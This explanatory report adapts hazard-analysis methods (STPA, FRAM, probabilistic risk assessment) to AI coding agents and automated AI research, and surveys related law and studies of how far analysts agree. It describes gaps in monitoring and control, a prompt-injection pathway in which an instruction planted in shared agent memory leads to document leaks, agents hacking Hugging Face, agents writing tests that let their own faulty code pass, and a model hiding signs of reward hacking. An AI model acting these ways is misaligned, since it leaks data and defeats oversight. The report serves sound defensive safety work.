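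Many of the rules also have no named author. For example, an automatic check compares each of the agents' commands with the permitted list, but the documents don't specify who writes the list or decides when to extend it. The same is true of the access rules, the sandbox settings and the tests that flag risky changes to the code. Suppose staff add two commands a week to the list, each for a good reason. After a year the agents can run about a hundred more commands without approval, and nobody has considered the new list as a whole. Code reviewers wouldn't catch this, because they judge one change at a time.

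The third pattern concerns authority over deployment. A senior safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but the team found no named counterpart with authority to reduce a model's deployment. However, another row of the team's table gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The remaining gap is that nobody is responsible for pausing a model already in use, which the team had already counted among the four actions without an owner.

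These are all gaps in the public record, and a company may have someone doing each of these jobs without having said so. In July 2026, after the study, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model for long tasks that the company had put into limited internal use. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access to it, so someone there had the authority to do that. Naming that person would still be useful, because outsiders could then ask whether they are also responsible for meeting research deadlines.

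The team then compared the requirements they had derived with other evidence, including operational research, investigative journalism and whistleblowers' accounts. They classed each requirement as supported, violated or unknown, and treated every unknown as something companies should disclose. The paper doesn't report how many requirements fell into each class, so readers can't tell how much of the problem is a lack of documentation rather than a lack of control.

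### A stop command that comes too late

For the STPA, the analysts used a simpler model with three controllers: the safety and security team, the software engineer and the agent. The three have seven control actions between them, and the analysts listed 22 unsafe variants of these. In one, the safety and security team stops an agent only after it has produced harmful output.

One cause is that the safety team correctly recognises that it should stop the agent, but the company's decision process takes so long that the command no longer helps. Another is delayed feedback, because a warning can be in the monitoring system for some time before it reaches anyone who can act on it. This delay is plausible because Anthropic and OpenAI have both published descriptions of monitoring that examines a session after it has ended.

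An invented timeline shows how the delays add up:

| Time | Event | Added delay |
|---|---|---:|
| 10:00 | The agent makes a harmful change | – |
| 15:00 | The session ends and the monitor examines it | 5 hours |
| 15:30 | A person sees the warning | 30 minutes |
| 17:00 | A manager approves the stop command | 90 minutes |

The command arrives seven hours after the harmful change and two hours after the session ends, so it helps only if the agent has started another task or other agents are doing the same thing. Letting the person on duty stop an agent without approval would save 90 minutes, and monitoring during the session could save most of the first five hours. A more accurate monitor would not shorten the delay, because this one gave a correct warning.

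The composite company's most autonomous agents have a faster safeguard, a classifier that can block individual actions before they happen. But according to the public record, nobody had yet evaluated it against the company's list of risks.

The team identified two more possible causes of the late command. The warning may be buried in a large volume of routine data, or other automated systems may already have used the harmful output, in which case stopping the agent doesn't undo the damage. To address this, one of the study's safety constraints requires the company to slow the agents down or hold back their output whenever oversight falls behind.

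Carlucci and colleagues call their results exploratory rather than exhaustive, and the analysis does have some gaps. The table of unsafe control actions links the late command to three hazards but not to the sixth hazard, agents acting faster than people can intervene, which describes it best. The column for actions that stop too soon or last too long is empty for all seven control actions. One of those actions is replacing an agent's output with that of a more trusted model, which the safety team could easily stop too soon. An earlier STPA of a research agent did include a shutdown that lasts too long.

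A language model drafted about 250 loss scenarios, roughly three for each combination of an unsafe action and one of the four places in the control loop where a cause can lie. The team verified the scenarios but found them too specific to be useful, so they had a separate copy of the model group them into about 30 general types. Using the model saved a lot of work, but a cause that the first copy never suggested had little chance of appearing in the final list.

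### How FRAM works

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM for studying accidents. According to Patriarca (2020), the first description appeared in 2004, when the "A" stood for "Accident". Analysts have since used FRAM most in aviation, followed by health care.

*The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) starts from the idea that work goes well and badly for much the same reasons. People rarely have exactly the time, information and tools that a procedure assumes, so they adjust. For example, a nurse skips a form during an emergency, or a programmer approves a small change after a quick look. These adjustments are approximate, but they nearly always work. *Where the rubber meets the road*, in a discussion of clinical guidelines, points out that people label such adjustments in hindsight, calling them correct if they worked and errors if they ended badly.

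A single adjustment is seldom large enough to cause an accident, but several can coincide and amplify each other. Hollnagel calls this *functional resonance*, by analogy with a bridge that sways more and more under small, regular pushes. Adjustments can also cancel each other out. *FRAM* (2024), guidance from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), gives the example of making coffee. A badly placed filter may collapse when somebody pours in the water, but people usually check the filter first.

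The analyst begins by listing the *functions*, the activities that the work requires, and describes each with up to six *aspects*. The activity of reviewing a code change might have these:

| Aspect | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the activity, or what it transforms | The change that a developer submits |
| Output | The result | An accepted or rejected change |
| Precondition | What must be true before it can begin | The automatic tests have finished |
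| Resource | What it needs or uses up | The reviewer's time |
| Control | What regulates it | The company's rules for reviews |
| Time | Deadlines and the order of events | A release planned for Friday |

Two functions have a *coupling* when the output of one is an aspect of the other. For instance, the developer's function of writing software produces the software that is the input to the review. Functions whose variation matters to the analysis are in the foreground. Functions that the analyst can treat as constant during the task are in the background, and they form the model's boundary.

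In the second step, the analyst describes how each output varies in timing and precision. It can come too early, on time, too late or never, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. An acceptable output is usable, but whoever receives it has to adjust. For example, if a developer's description of a change is a little vague, the reviewer has to guess part of the change's purpose. In the third step, the analyst follows the couplings to find variations that could reinforce each other. In the fourth, the analyst decides how to monitor and either dampen or encourage them.

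By default, analysts using FRAM assume that technology varies very little, that people vary a lot and quickly, and that organisations vary a lot but slowly. This suits ordinary programming tools such as automatic style checkers, which apply the same rules every time. The *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) included FRAM diagrams of code review with and without such a checker. An AI agent's work can vary as much as a person's, and at machine speed, so Carlucci and colleagues dropped the assumption of low variability for the agent. Hollnagel's guide allows this when there is reason to expect variation, but they think FRAM may need a formal category for functions that are neither ordinary technology nor human.

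### Four ways that working safeguards could weaken

The team's FRAM model has four foreground functions: a developer directs the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automatic tests decide what enters the codebase, and monitors examine the agent's activity. The company's policies and computing infrastructure are in the background. The team then asked what could happen if several outputs were merely acceptable at the same time, and found four patterns.

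The safeguards may weaken together over time. Staff might grant exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and send more changes to the same number of reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure to work faster and reduce the margin for error. One set of policies also shapes all four functions, so a single policy change can weaken several safeguards at once.

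Suppose the developer's own check, the code review and the monitor each independently miss 10 per cent of harmful changes. One harmful change in a thousand then gets past all three. If each safeguard weakens over time and misses 20 per cent, still independently, eight in a thousand get through. If the safeguards also come to miss the same changes, the number could reach 200 in a thousand, even though each safeguard's miss rate has only doubled.

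The team's model doesn't fully capture this pattern because it leaves out reviewers' time. The team reasoned that this time is always available in normal operation, but the drift depends partly on more and more changes competing for it.

Replacing the model can have a similar effect overnight. The monitors, alert thresholds and review rules suit the old model, and the new one may be more capable or fail in different ways. These safeguards fit worst if staff start using the new model before the company has finished testing it or updating the monitors. OpenAI had a similar problem with its model for long tasks, though the outdated safeguard was a set of tests rather than a monitor. OpenAI limited access at first so it could discover the new failures while few people were using the model.

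The codebase can also fill up with the agent's own work. An agent reads existing code before it writes more, and later reads what it added. Suppose a codebase of a million lines grows by 50,000 lines a month, and agents write 80 per cent of the new lines, including tests and documentation. Agents would have written 30 per cent of the codebase after one year and about 44 per cent after two. An agent that habitually fails to handle empty files may also write tests that never use one, so its faulty code passes.

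The company could guard against this by keeping tests that the agents can't change. Tests written by another AI model would help less if that model had the same blind spots as the agents. The team raises the same concern about AI code reviewers and monitors.

Finally, the agent's explanation can anchor the reviewer. The code arrives with an account of what it does and why, and a person who reads the account first tends to confirm it instead of forming an independent view. This can happen without any deception, since the agent may mistakenly believe a security check is redundant and describe it that way. The team expects anchoring to affect careful reviewers as well as rushed ones. To counter it, reviewers could note what the code does before they see the explanation, though this would take more of their time.

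### Discarded patterns and missing observations

The team also reports two patterns that it dropped. One, in which information left the company as a side effect of ordinary work, seemed unrealistic given the baseline safeguards. The other, in which the software behind the safeguards deteriorated, turned out to be a matter of ordinary software quality management. A language model had helped identify the couplings and suggest patterns, so it is reassuring that people rejected some candidates. But the team dismissed the information leak because of safeguards that, according to another of its patterns, could weaken together. It would have been safer to keep the leak on the list, with a note on which safeguards have to hold.

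The largest weakness is that Carlucci and colleagues had only documents and did not observe the work. They can show that the couplings make drift possible, but not that any company's safeguards have drifted or how strongly explanations influence reviewers. Hollnagel distinguishes *work as imagined*, in procedures and managers' descriptions, from *work as done*, and intends FRAM mainly for work as done. ICAO considers FRAM better suited to systems already in operation than to those at the concept stage, and notes that it requires detailed information.

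Analysts of a planned system can avoid part of this problem by observing the work that the system will join. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems*, which concerns planned robots that would help with wound care after surgery, bases its FRAM model on 28 observations of existing practice. An AI company could watch its reviewers before introducing a new agent, and record how often they read the explanation first or approve a change without running it.

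FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately adapted its behaviour to defeat the safeguards would violate this assumption. None of the four patterns requires such an agent, so they matter even if no model is trying to defeat the safeguards. But they don't show how much worse the problems would be if one were. If an honest mistake can anchor a reviewer, deliberate deception would probably mislead that reviewer even more easily. STPA doesn't make this assumption about agents, and the team's STPA scenarios include false or fabricated feedback.

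### What each method added

Each analysis produced findings that the other two didn't:

| Method | What the team examined | A finding specific to it |
|---|---|---|
| STECA | Public frameworks and laws | Nobody is named as responsible for pausing a model in use |
| STPA | Commands and feedback between three controllers | The approval procedure can make a correct stop command useless |
| FRAM | Everyday variation in four activities | A change in policy can weaken several safeguards at once |

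Slow monitoring appeared in all three analyses. With STECA, the team noticed the 30-minute delay. With STPA, they connected delays to a late stop command, and with FRAM, they saw that a warning may reach reviewers after the code has entered the codebase.

The methods overlap more than the paper's summary suggests. The STPA scenarios already included people who trust an agent too much because it has performed well before, and people who stop reacting to warnings after many harmless ones. A team that used only STPA would therefore have been well placed to find the drift and anchoring patterns. STPA also identified the hazard of an agent influencing its own evaluation, and FRAM showed how ordinary use could cause this. The clearest benefit of adding FRAM was showing that different safeguards can weaken for the same reason.

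Carlucci and colleagues recommend using STECA first, then STPA and then FRAM, so each analysis can build on the one before. They ran the three in parallel for practical reasons, so this order is untested. They left ranking the findings to people with access to a company's internal data.

It isn't clear that a company needs all three methods to find a missing owner or an overloaded reviewer. Its own engineers might have named several such problems in an afternoon's discussion, and the study had no comparison group that tried this.

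### What companies would have to disclose

The findings call for two kinds of disclosure. The first is a good description of the control structure, including who can pause a model, who writes the rules and what feedback they receive. This would fill most of the gaps found with STECA and STPA, and a company could publish it once and update it when something changes. The second is regular reporting, which is needed to detect drift because a description of a review may be accurate when published and badly out of date six months later.

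To detect drift, the team proposes that companies regularly report figures on how the safeguards are working. These would include the share of agent activity that the monitors cover, the time between an alert and an intervention, and the number of changes agents make compared with the number reviewers can handle. Companies would also report the quality of a sample of reviews, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions and sandbox rules.

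Some of these figures could help an attacker if companies published them in full. The team therefore suggests that companies publish only summary or redacted indicators in safety reports and give the full operational data to an auditor in confidence. The auditor could be a national AI safety institute or a private firm under contract.

An average response time can look reassuring even when some responses are very slow. Suppose a company acts on 90 alerts after 5 minutes each and on another 10 after 155 minutes each. The average is 20 minutes, but one alert in ten took more than two and a half hours. A useful public indicator would also give the time for the slowest tenth, and the auditor would need the individual cases to find out whether the slow ones were the serious ones.

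The legal basis for such reporting is incomplete. SB 53 explicitly covers catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models, but Carlucci and colleagues find that current AI rules don't generally require operational figures. It is unclear whether the European Union's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all. Pistillo gives several arguments that it does, along with possible exceptions, including one for systems whose sole purpose is scientific research and development. An AI company could try to use that exception for agents that help build its next model.

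Outside experts have already examined one serious incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, published their analysis in late August 2026, at the same time as OpenAI's own technical report. The proposed auditor would go further by receiving data at regular intervals, including from months without any incident, when the company could still correct a drift easily.

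## Ranking hazards and choosing what to watch

A hazard analysis usually finds more hazards than anyone can act on. The study of coding agents started from about 250 loss scenarios. If an engineer spent a week on each, a team of five would need about a year. Unlike a system already in use, a planned system has no record of how often each failure happens or how much harm it does, so the ranking depends on judgement.

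### How aviation ranked changes

The Future Aviation Safety Team ranked its areas of change in workshops with about 90 aviation professionals. Smith and colleagues report that the criteria included the scope of each change, its timing and its interactions with other changes. The participants used the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare items two at a time instead of scoring a whole list.

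Suppose the company with the shared memory wants to rank three changes. For each pair, the group decides which change matters more for safety and by how much, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (far more important). The reverse comparison gets the inverse number. These answers are invented:

| | Shared memory | New attack tools | Fewer experienced operators | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared memory | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.65 |
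| New attack tools | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.23 |
| Fewer experienced operators | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.12 |

To find the weights, the group multiplies the three numbers in each row and takes the cube root, which gives 2.47, 0.87 and 0.46. It then divides each result by their sum, 3.80.

The comparisons also reveal inconsistent judgements. If the memory matters three times as much as the attack tools, and the tools twice as much as the loss of operators, the memory should matter six times as much as the loss of operators. The group said five, which is close enough. If it had put the loss of operators above the memory, its answers would have been circular, and it would have had to discuss them again.

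Long lists are a problem because 150 changes form 11,175 pairs. The weights are also only relative. They add up to one even if every change is trivial, so a high weight doesn't show that a change is dangerous.

The highest-ranked change was "Reliance on automation supporting a complex air transportation system". In 2004 the team studied automation on the flight deck, identified 286 hazards and prioritised 21. It grouped these into four themes: the combined system of aircraft, ground and space equipment, the interaction between crews and automation, general threats, and the absence of a person on board. Smith and colleagues don't explain how the team chose the 21, so a reader can't tell whether the other 265 were unlikely, minor or just hard to fix. An AI company should record why it sets a hazard aside, because a later change may make that reason invalid.

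### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, rather than only ranking hazards. Engineers developed it for nuclear power and spaceflight, and Wisakanto and colleagues adapted it for AI in 2025. Assessors can use the group's spreadsheet to work through the steps for a hazard such as the instruction planted in the shared memory.

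The assessors begin with a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its means of affecting the world, and the areas of life it could harm. For each entry, they ask what could go wrong if it were as strong as is plausible while everything else stayed the same. They consider harm both from the system succeeding at something nobody wants and from it failing. The planted instruction involves both, because a copy is good at finding and sending documents but bad at recognising that a note is an outsider's command.

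They then write out a causal pathway. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of a malicious document that enters an AI system's knowledge base. The system later retrieves it, follows the instructions inside and forwards private data. For the shared memory, the assessors might estimate the chance of each step within a year, given that the earlier steps have happened:

- An attacker plants an instruction where a copy will read it: 0.5.
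- The copy writes the instruction into the memory: 0.2.
- A copy with access to documents retrieves the instruction and obeys it: 0.3.
- The documents leave the company before anyone intervenes: 0.5.

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

The assessors must record the assumptions and evidence behind each estimate, and how much the result would change if a critical assumption were wrong. The 0.3 might come from tests like OpenAI's, in which hostile web content misled the agent in a third of cases. Using that figure assumes that a copy trusts the company's own memory about as much as a web page, but it may well trust the memory more.

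The method places the result in broad bands, because nobody can justify an exact probability for an event without precedent. Each likelihood band in this part of the table covers a factor of ten. There are six severity bands, and a standard table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9. The part relevant to this example looks like this:

| Likelihood | At least 1 death or $10 million | At least 20 deaths or $200 million | At least 700 deaths or $7 billion |
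|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

If the leak would cost the company and its customers $50 million, the risk level is 4. A version in which copies leak many more documents might cost $300 million but be a tenth as likely. Its risk level is also 4, so the assessors record both versions.

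When several people assess a system, they estimate separately and then compare their reasoning wherever they differ widely. If they still disagree, the highest well-justified estimate stands. The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of the taxonomy, so that averaging can't hide a serious risk. But a group shows the same level whether it has one scenario at level 5 or ten, and readers have to consult a separate table for the count.

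The bands also group very different risks together. A 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a near-certain loss of $199 million both score 4, although the expected losses are $100,000 and almost $200 million. The severity table probably contains an error. It equates 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, but four of the other five bands use $10 million per death, which would make the figure $400 billion. An assessor who relied on the dollar figure would put a $100 billion loss one band too high.

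### Do rough numbers help?

Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They argue that estimates force people to state their assumptions, which others can then challenge. For a possible catastrophe, even a probability well below 1 per cent can justify action, so the estimate doesn't have to be precise. A company that refuses to estimate still has to decide which hazards its engineers will work on, and may choose the ones people discuss most.

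Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the hazards in their study of coding agents. A credible ranking would need data on how often things go wrong and models of the consequences, and neither is public. They thought estimates based only on public documents would falsely appear to have a quantitative basis. Ziosi and colleagues similarly warn that scores in general can conceal uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk or allocate resources.

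The example supports the objection. If all four estimates for the planted instruction were double the true values, the true chance would be one sixteenth of 1.5 per cent, or about 0.09 per cent, and the risk level would fall from 4 to 2. Estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two when nobody has built the system. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that their estimates are subjective and hard to validate, and that another team might not reproduce them. Their paper doesn't include a complete assessment of a real system that would show how much teams' estimates differ.

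The two positions differ less than they appear to, because Carlucci and colleagues expect people inside a company to rank the hazards using its incident history and monitoring data. They object to outsiders ranking hazards without that information. But even insiders have little relevant data for a system that is only planned. A sensible rule is to treat two hazards as tied if plausible changes to the estimates would reverse their order.

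Analysts can rank some hazards without numbers. If two designs differ only in that one lets a copy send documents freely and the other requires a person's approval, the same leak is more likely in the first. Analysts can also replace likelihood with vulnerability. An outsider who can't estimate how often attackers will try may be able to see from a published plan that nothing would stop them. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, strongly recommended risk matrices to AI companies, including a version that combines a risk's severity with the system's vulnerability to it.

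### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Quantitative modelling of AI risks is most advanced for the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, where researchers have built nine models. In the procedure Ziosi and colleagues describe, the researchers choose a representative attack, divide it into steps and estimate how the attack would go without AI. They then use test results and other indicators to estimate how much AI helps at each step, and combine the estimates into an overall risk.

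Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms without AI, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $200,000. The annual loss is $4 million. If AI writes better phishing messages and finds targets faster, there might be 2,000 attempts with a 3 per cent success rate, which would raise the loss to $12 million. All these figures are invented, but an analyst could check the figures without AI against records of real attacks.

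Cybersecurity specialists also have a standard catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, and decades of data on attackers, neither of which exists for loss of control. According to Carlucci and colleagues, tests of what a model is inclined to do, as opposed to what it can do, are too immature to supply the missing figures. An estimate of loss-of-control risk would therefore rest almost entirely on judgement, whereas the cyber models use judgement mainly to estimate the effect of AI. That effect is still hard to estimate, because a model may help a real criminal much less, or more, than its test results suggest.

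### Watch items

Ranking separates the hazards that need action now from those that can wait. Each hazard that can wait should have a watch item, so that somebody notices when it needs action. Masson and Morier list identifying watch items as one requirement for any method of assessing future risks. A useful watch item has an observable sign, a threshold, an owner and a prepared response. Without an owner, everyone may see the sign and assume that somebody else is dealing with it. The threshold should be agreed in advance, because otherwise people under pressure to release a product can always decide that the sign isn't serious yet.

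Here are two for planned AI systems, with invented thresholds and responses:

| | Agents with web reading and a shared memory | An automated AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The memory holds an outsider's instructions | Research that nobody has examined shapes the next model |
| Sign | A harmless test instruction from the company's own web page appears in the memory | The share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents complete without human intervention |
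| Threshold | One appearance | 47 per cent |
| Owner | The security engineer on duty | A named safety manager |
| Response | Stop all writing to the memory and restore the last clean version | Train reviewers to check random samples of the agents' work |

The threshold for the researcher is set low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose the company decides that people intervene too rarely to serve as a check once the share reaches 60 per cent. At OpenAI, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent in the seven months to October 2026, or about 3 points a month. If finding and training reviewers takes four months, the share would rise by about 13 points, so the company has to start looking for them when it reaches 47 per cent. At the same pace, OpenAI would reach 47 per cent around February 2027.

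A company needs both kinds of sign, since the memory test checks whether a safeguard works and the completion rate shows whether exposure to the hazard is growing. Neither is conclusive. For example, an attacker's instruction may get through even if the test instruction doesn't. A sign can also become misleading. In Google's small training run, the model used fewer suspicious words while its solutions showed more evidence of hacking.

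Early signs are often ambiguous. In 2004 the Future Aviation Safety Team surveyed more than 190 pilots, and one of the "weak signals" it identified was that pilots would have trouble keeping up their hands-on flying skills as automation advanced. A sign like this wouldn't justify grounding aircraft, but it could justify measuring those skills. Watch items for an AI system can likewise have a low threshold for investigating and a higher one for stopping the system.

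Some events should lead to a new assessment regardless of any warning signs. Wisakanto and colleagues list major model updates, newly discovered ways to exploit the system, and scheduled reviews. They also want a named person to be responsible for starting the next assessment.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report incidents and publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks, including loss of control, but lets them choose their risk management practices. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes this approach as trusting developers to design suitable practices and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. In November 2026, California was still beginning to implement the law, and one open question was how detailed the frameworks should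 be. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about method. Signing is voluntary, and developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could fine providers of general-purpose models from August 2026. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the code calls for risk modelling, monitoring after release and, under certain conditions, independent assessors. It also tells developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, to allow for improvements in the model's capabilities after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code doesn't settle the dispute over numbers, because it accepts a probability distribution, a risk matrix or a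 verbal rating such as "moderate".

California may soon require more. Under recommendations the state released on 18 November 2026, it would set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Such a cap could apply before any harm had occurred, so officials would need to analyse possible harms in advance to decide where to set it.

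These are still proposals. Moses (2026) points out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no current California law sets a safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release. Two recent laws deal with auditors, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, with the approval criteria due in May 2027, and the other creates a register of AI auditors from 2029.

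California legislators introduced AI bills in December 2026, including some on self-improving AI and independent oversight. A draft federal law could override parts of this legislation. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would block state rules on developing AI models for three years after enactment, though nobody had formally introduced it in Congress. If Congress passed it in 2027, the block would still be in force in March 2028, when OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher.

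## Whether analysts agree and how much they miss

A ranking can only include hazards that somebody has found. Accidents eventually reveal some of what an analysis missed, but developers can find signs of gaps much sooner by having separate teams analyse the same system or by using separate methods. If the resulting lists differ a lot, at least one must be incomplete or wrong, though lists that agree may still omit the same hazards. Much of the evidence comes from health care, where researchers have run such comparisons on everyday procedures.

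### Two teams using the same method

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) followed up an experiment begun in 2009, in which two groups of staff, from two hospitals in the same English trust, carried out separate FMEAs of how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Both groups divided the work into the same five main steps, and each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 failures appeared on both lists. Each group therefore found about a third of the failures the other found, and only 60 per cent of the 83 they found between them. The groups also scored the failures so differently that they would have fixed different problems first.

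The researchers then checked the results in four ways. One researcher followed pharmacists around the wards for two weeks and confirmed the main steps the groups had described. Next, the team asked 56 other professionals to review the lists. Only three replied, but one pointed out missing failures, such as not checking for allergies.

The third check used three years of incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type that the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, which neither group had thought of. A HAZOP team would probably have found it, since the guide word "no" prompts the team to consider a dose not being given. The groups also expected most failures to happen at least monthly, while staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. This is weak evidence against the groups' estimates,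 because hospital staff report only a small fraction of what goes wrong.

Finally, Shebl and colleagues examined the arithmetic of FMEA scoring. Teams usually score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. But each scale only ranks failures, so a severity of 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4. Failures scored 3, 8, 8 and 8, 3, 8 both get 192 points, but raising the severity by one point increases the first total to 256 and the second only to 216.

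Teams can agree much more closely than this. Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021), in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, had two teams of pharmacists at one Sri Lankan hospital analyse how they dispense medicines. The teams listed 48 and 42 failures, and the paper counts 69 of these 90 entries as shared. Its detailed table doesn't quite match these totals, but it also puts the overlap above 70 per cent. But the same researcher led every meeting of both teams, and all the pharmacists had attended the same medication safety workshop a few months earlier, which may have pointed them to the same failures. The teams still scored some failures differently. For writing the wrong dose or frequency on a label, one team's total was 36 and the other's was 6.

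*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared seven expert teams' analyses of the same ammonia store. The teams that worked with probabilities ranked the dangerous scenarios in much the same order, although their estimates of how often each would occur differed widely. Deterministic methods, which don't weight scenarios by probability, could produce a completely different ranking. Before comparing rankings, two teams at an AI company should therefore agree on whether to weight scenarios by probability.

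### Two methods in one clinic

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts, Anderson and colleagues compared two methods at a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. They formed two groups of five, each with three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer. None of the ten had used such methods before. One group spent two hours on the structured what-if technique, and the other spent six hours, including lunch, on a version of FMEA adapted for health care. Both groups worked on the same day, with the same facilitators and the same diagram of tasks.

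| | What-if session | FMEA session |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Full match in the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partial match | 11 | 14 |
| No match | 33 | 42 |

The numbers of full matches differ because one broad risk could match two narrower ones. One partial match, for example, paired "unaware of patient transport needs" with a failure to notice any special requirement.

The sessions agreed least about the highest risks. The FMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 of the failures that it wanted to analyse further. None of the 12 had a full match in the what-if list, although about three would have had one if the full matches had been spread evenly. Five had a partial match and seven had no match, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that the patient understood a new dose. The FMEA group had found two of the what-if group's three top risks but hadn't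 rated them as high.

Nine of the ten participants nevertheless thought their own session had identified the most serious hazards, so their confidence is a poor guide to whether a list is complete.

The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the methods, because the people and the time available also differed. Potts and colleagues suggest that a longer FMEA might have found more. But the two English hospital groups used the same method, and each also found only about a third of the failures the other identified. This suggests that the choice of people may matter as much as the method, although the two studies may have judged matches differently.

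In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students at the University of Stuttgart looked for software safety requirements. STPA was more effective than fault trees or FMEA, but it also took the longest, which complicates the comparison.

### What the diagram left out

Both sessions at the warfarin service missed some problems that people there already knew about. Earlier incident investigations and observation of staff at work had identified poor communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a major risk, but it was largely absent from both new lists. The diagram covered only tasks under the service's own control, so the facilitators never reached the point where a patient passes from one organisation to another.

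Other omissions had a similar cause. Neither list adequately covered the choice and checking of blood-testing machines or the suitability of the rooms. These aren't steps in a sequence, so they don't fit naturally in a diagram of steps. The FMEA group discussed whether patients understood their treatment in general, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure, and never returned to it. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic takes blood samples.

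A second team won't correct this kind of omission if it works from the same diagram. Suppose two teams study the agents that share a memory, and their diagram ends at the company's servers. Both will probably miss what happens when a customer's email system forwards an agent's message to another company's agent. Their lists of hazards might agree closely, which would wrongly suggest that the lists are complete.

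Potts and colleagues recommend recording issues that seem out of scope and reviewing them regularly, in case the scope needs to change. A company could also let the second team draw its own diagram. If the teams compared their diagrams before comparing the hazards they found, they would discover some boundaries that one team had drawn too narrowly.

### Estimating what nobody found

The overlap between two lists of hazards can give a rough idea of how many hazards are on neither. Biologists use the same principle, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them, put them back and later catch more. If half the fish in the second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half the population.

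For hazards, one team's list is the first catch and the other team's is the second. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards, with m in common, a version of the formula that suits small numbers estimates the total as

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

At the warfarin service, n₁ was 72 and n₂ was 61. Counting each partial match as half a match makes m about 23, so

N = (73 × 62) / 24 − 1 ≈ 188.

Potts and colleagues give the figure as 190, which differs only because of rounding. Together, the two sessions found 72 + 61 − 23 = 110 risks, which leaves about 80 that neither found.

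The estimated total depends heavily on what counts as a match. If only full matches count, m is 17 and the estimate rises to about 250. If partial matches count as full ones, m is 28 and the estimate falls to about 155. Two researchers who compared the lists independently reached only moderate agreement at first and had to discuss the disputed cases.

The formula also assumes that a hazard one team has found is no more likely than any other to be found by the second team. This is rarely true, because some hazards are more obvious than others. Suppose a system has 100 obvious hazards and 100 obscure ones, and each team finds 60 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the obscure ones. Each team then lists 70 hazards. The lists will share about 36 obvious hazards and one obscure one, so m is 37 and the estimate is about 132, although the true number is 200. The obvious hazards produce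 most of the overlap, which makes both searches look more thorough than they were.

Conversely, the estimate will be too high if one method directs people to equipment and another directs them to communication, because the two lists will overlap less than two random samples would. The 190 doesn't include hazards outside the diagram, because neither group had a real chance of finding them.

#### Two contractors and one planned system

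A British defence project is a closer parallel to planned AI, because the equipment didn't exist yet. Two contractors were competing to supply it for a military vehicle, and both had to analyse its hazards under the same safety standard. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, compared the contractors' hazard lists halfway through the competition and again at the end. A different independent auditor matched the lists each time, and the second didn't know the first one's results.

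| | Halfway | At the end |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Found by both | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

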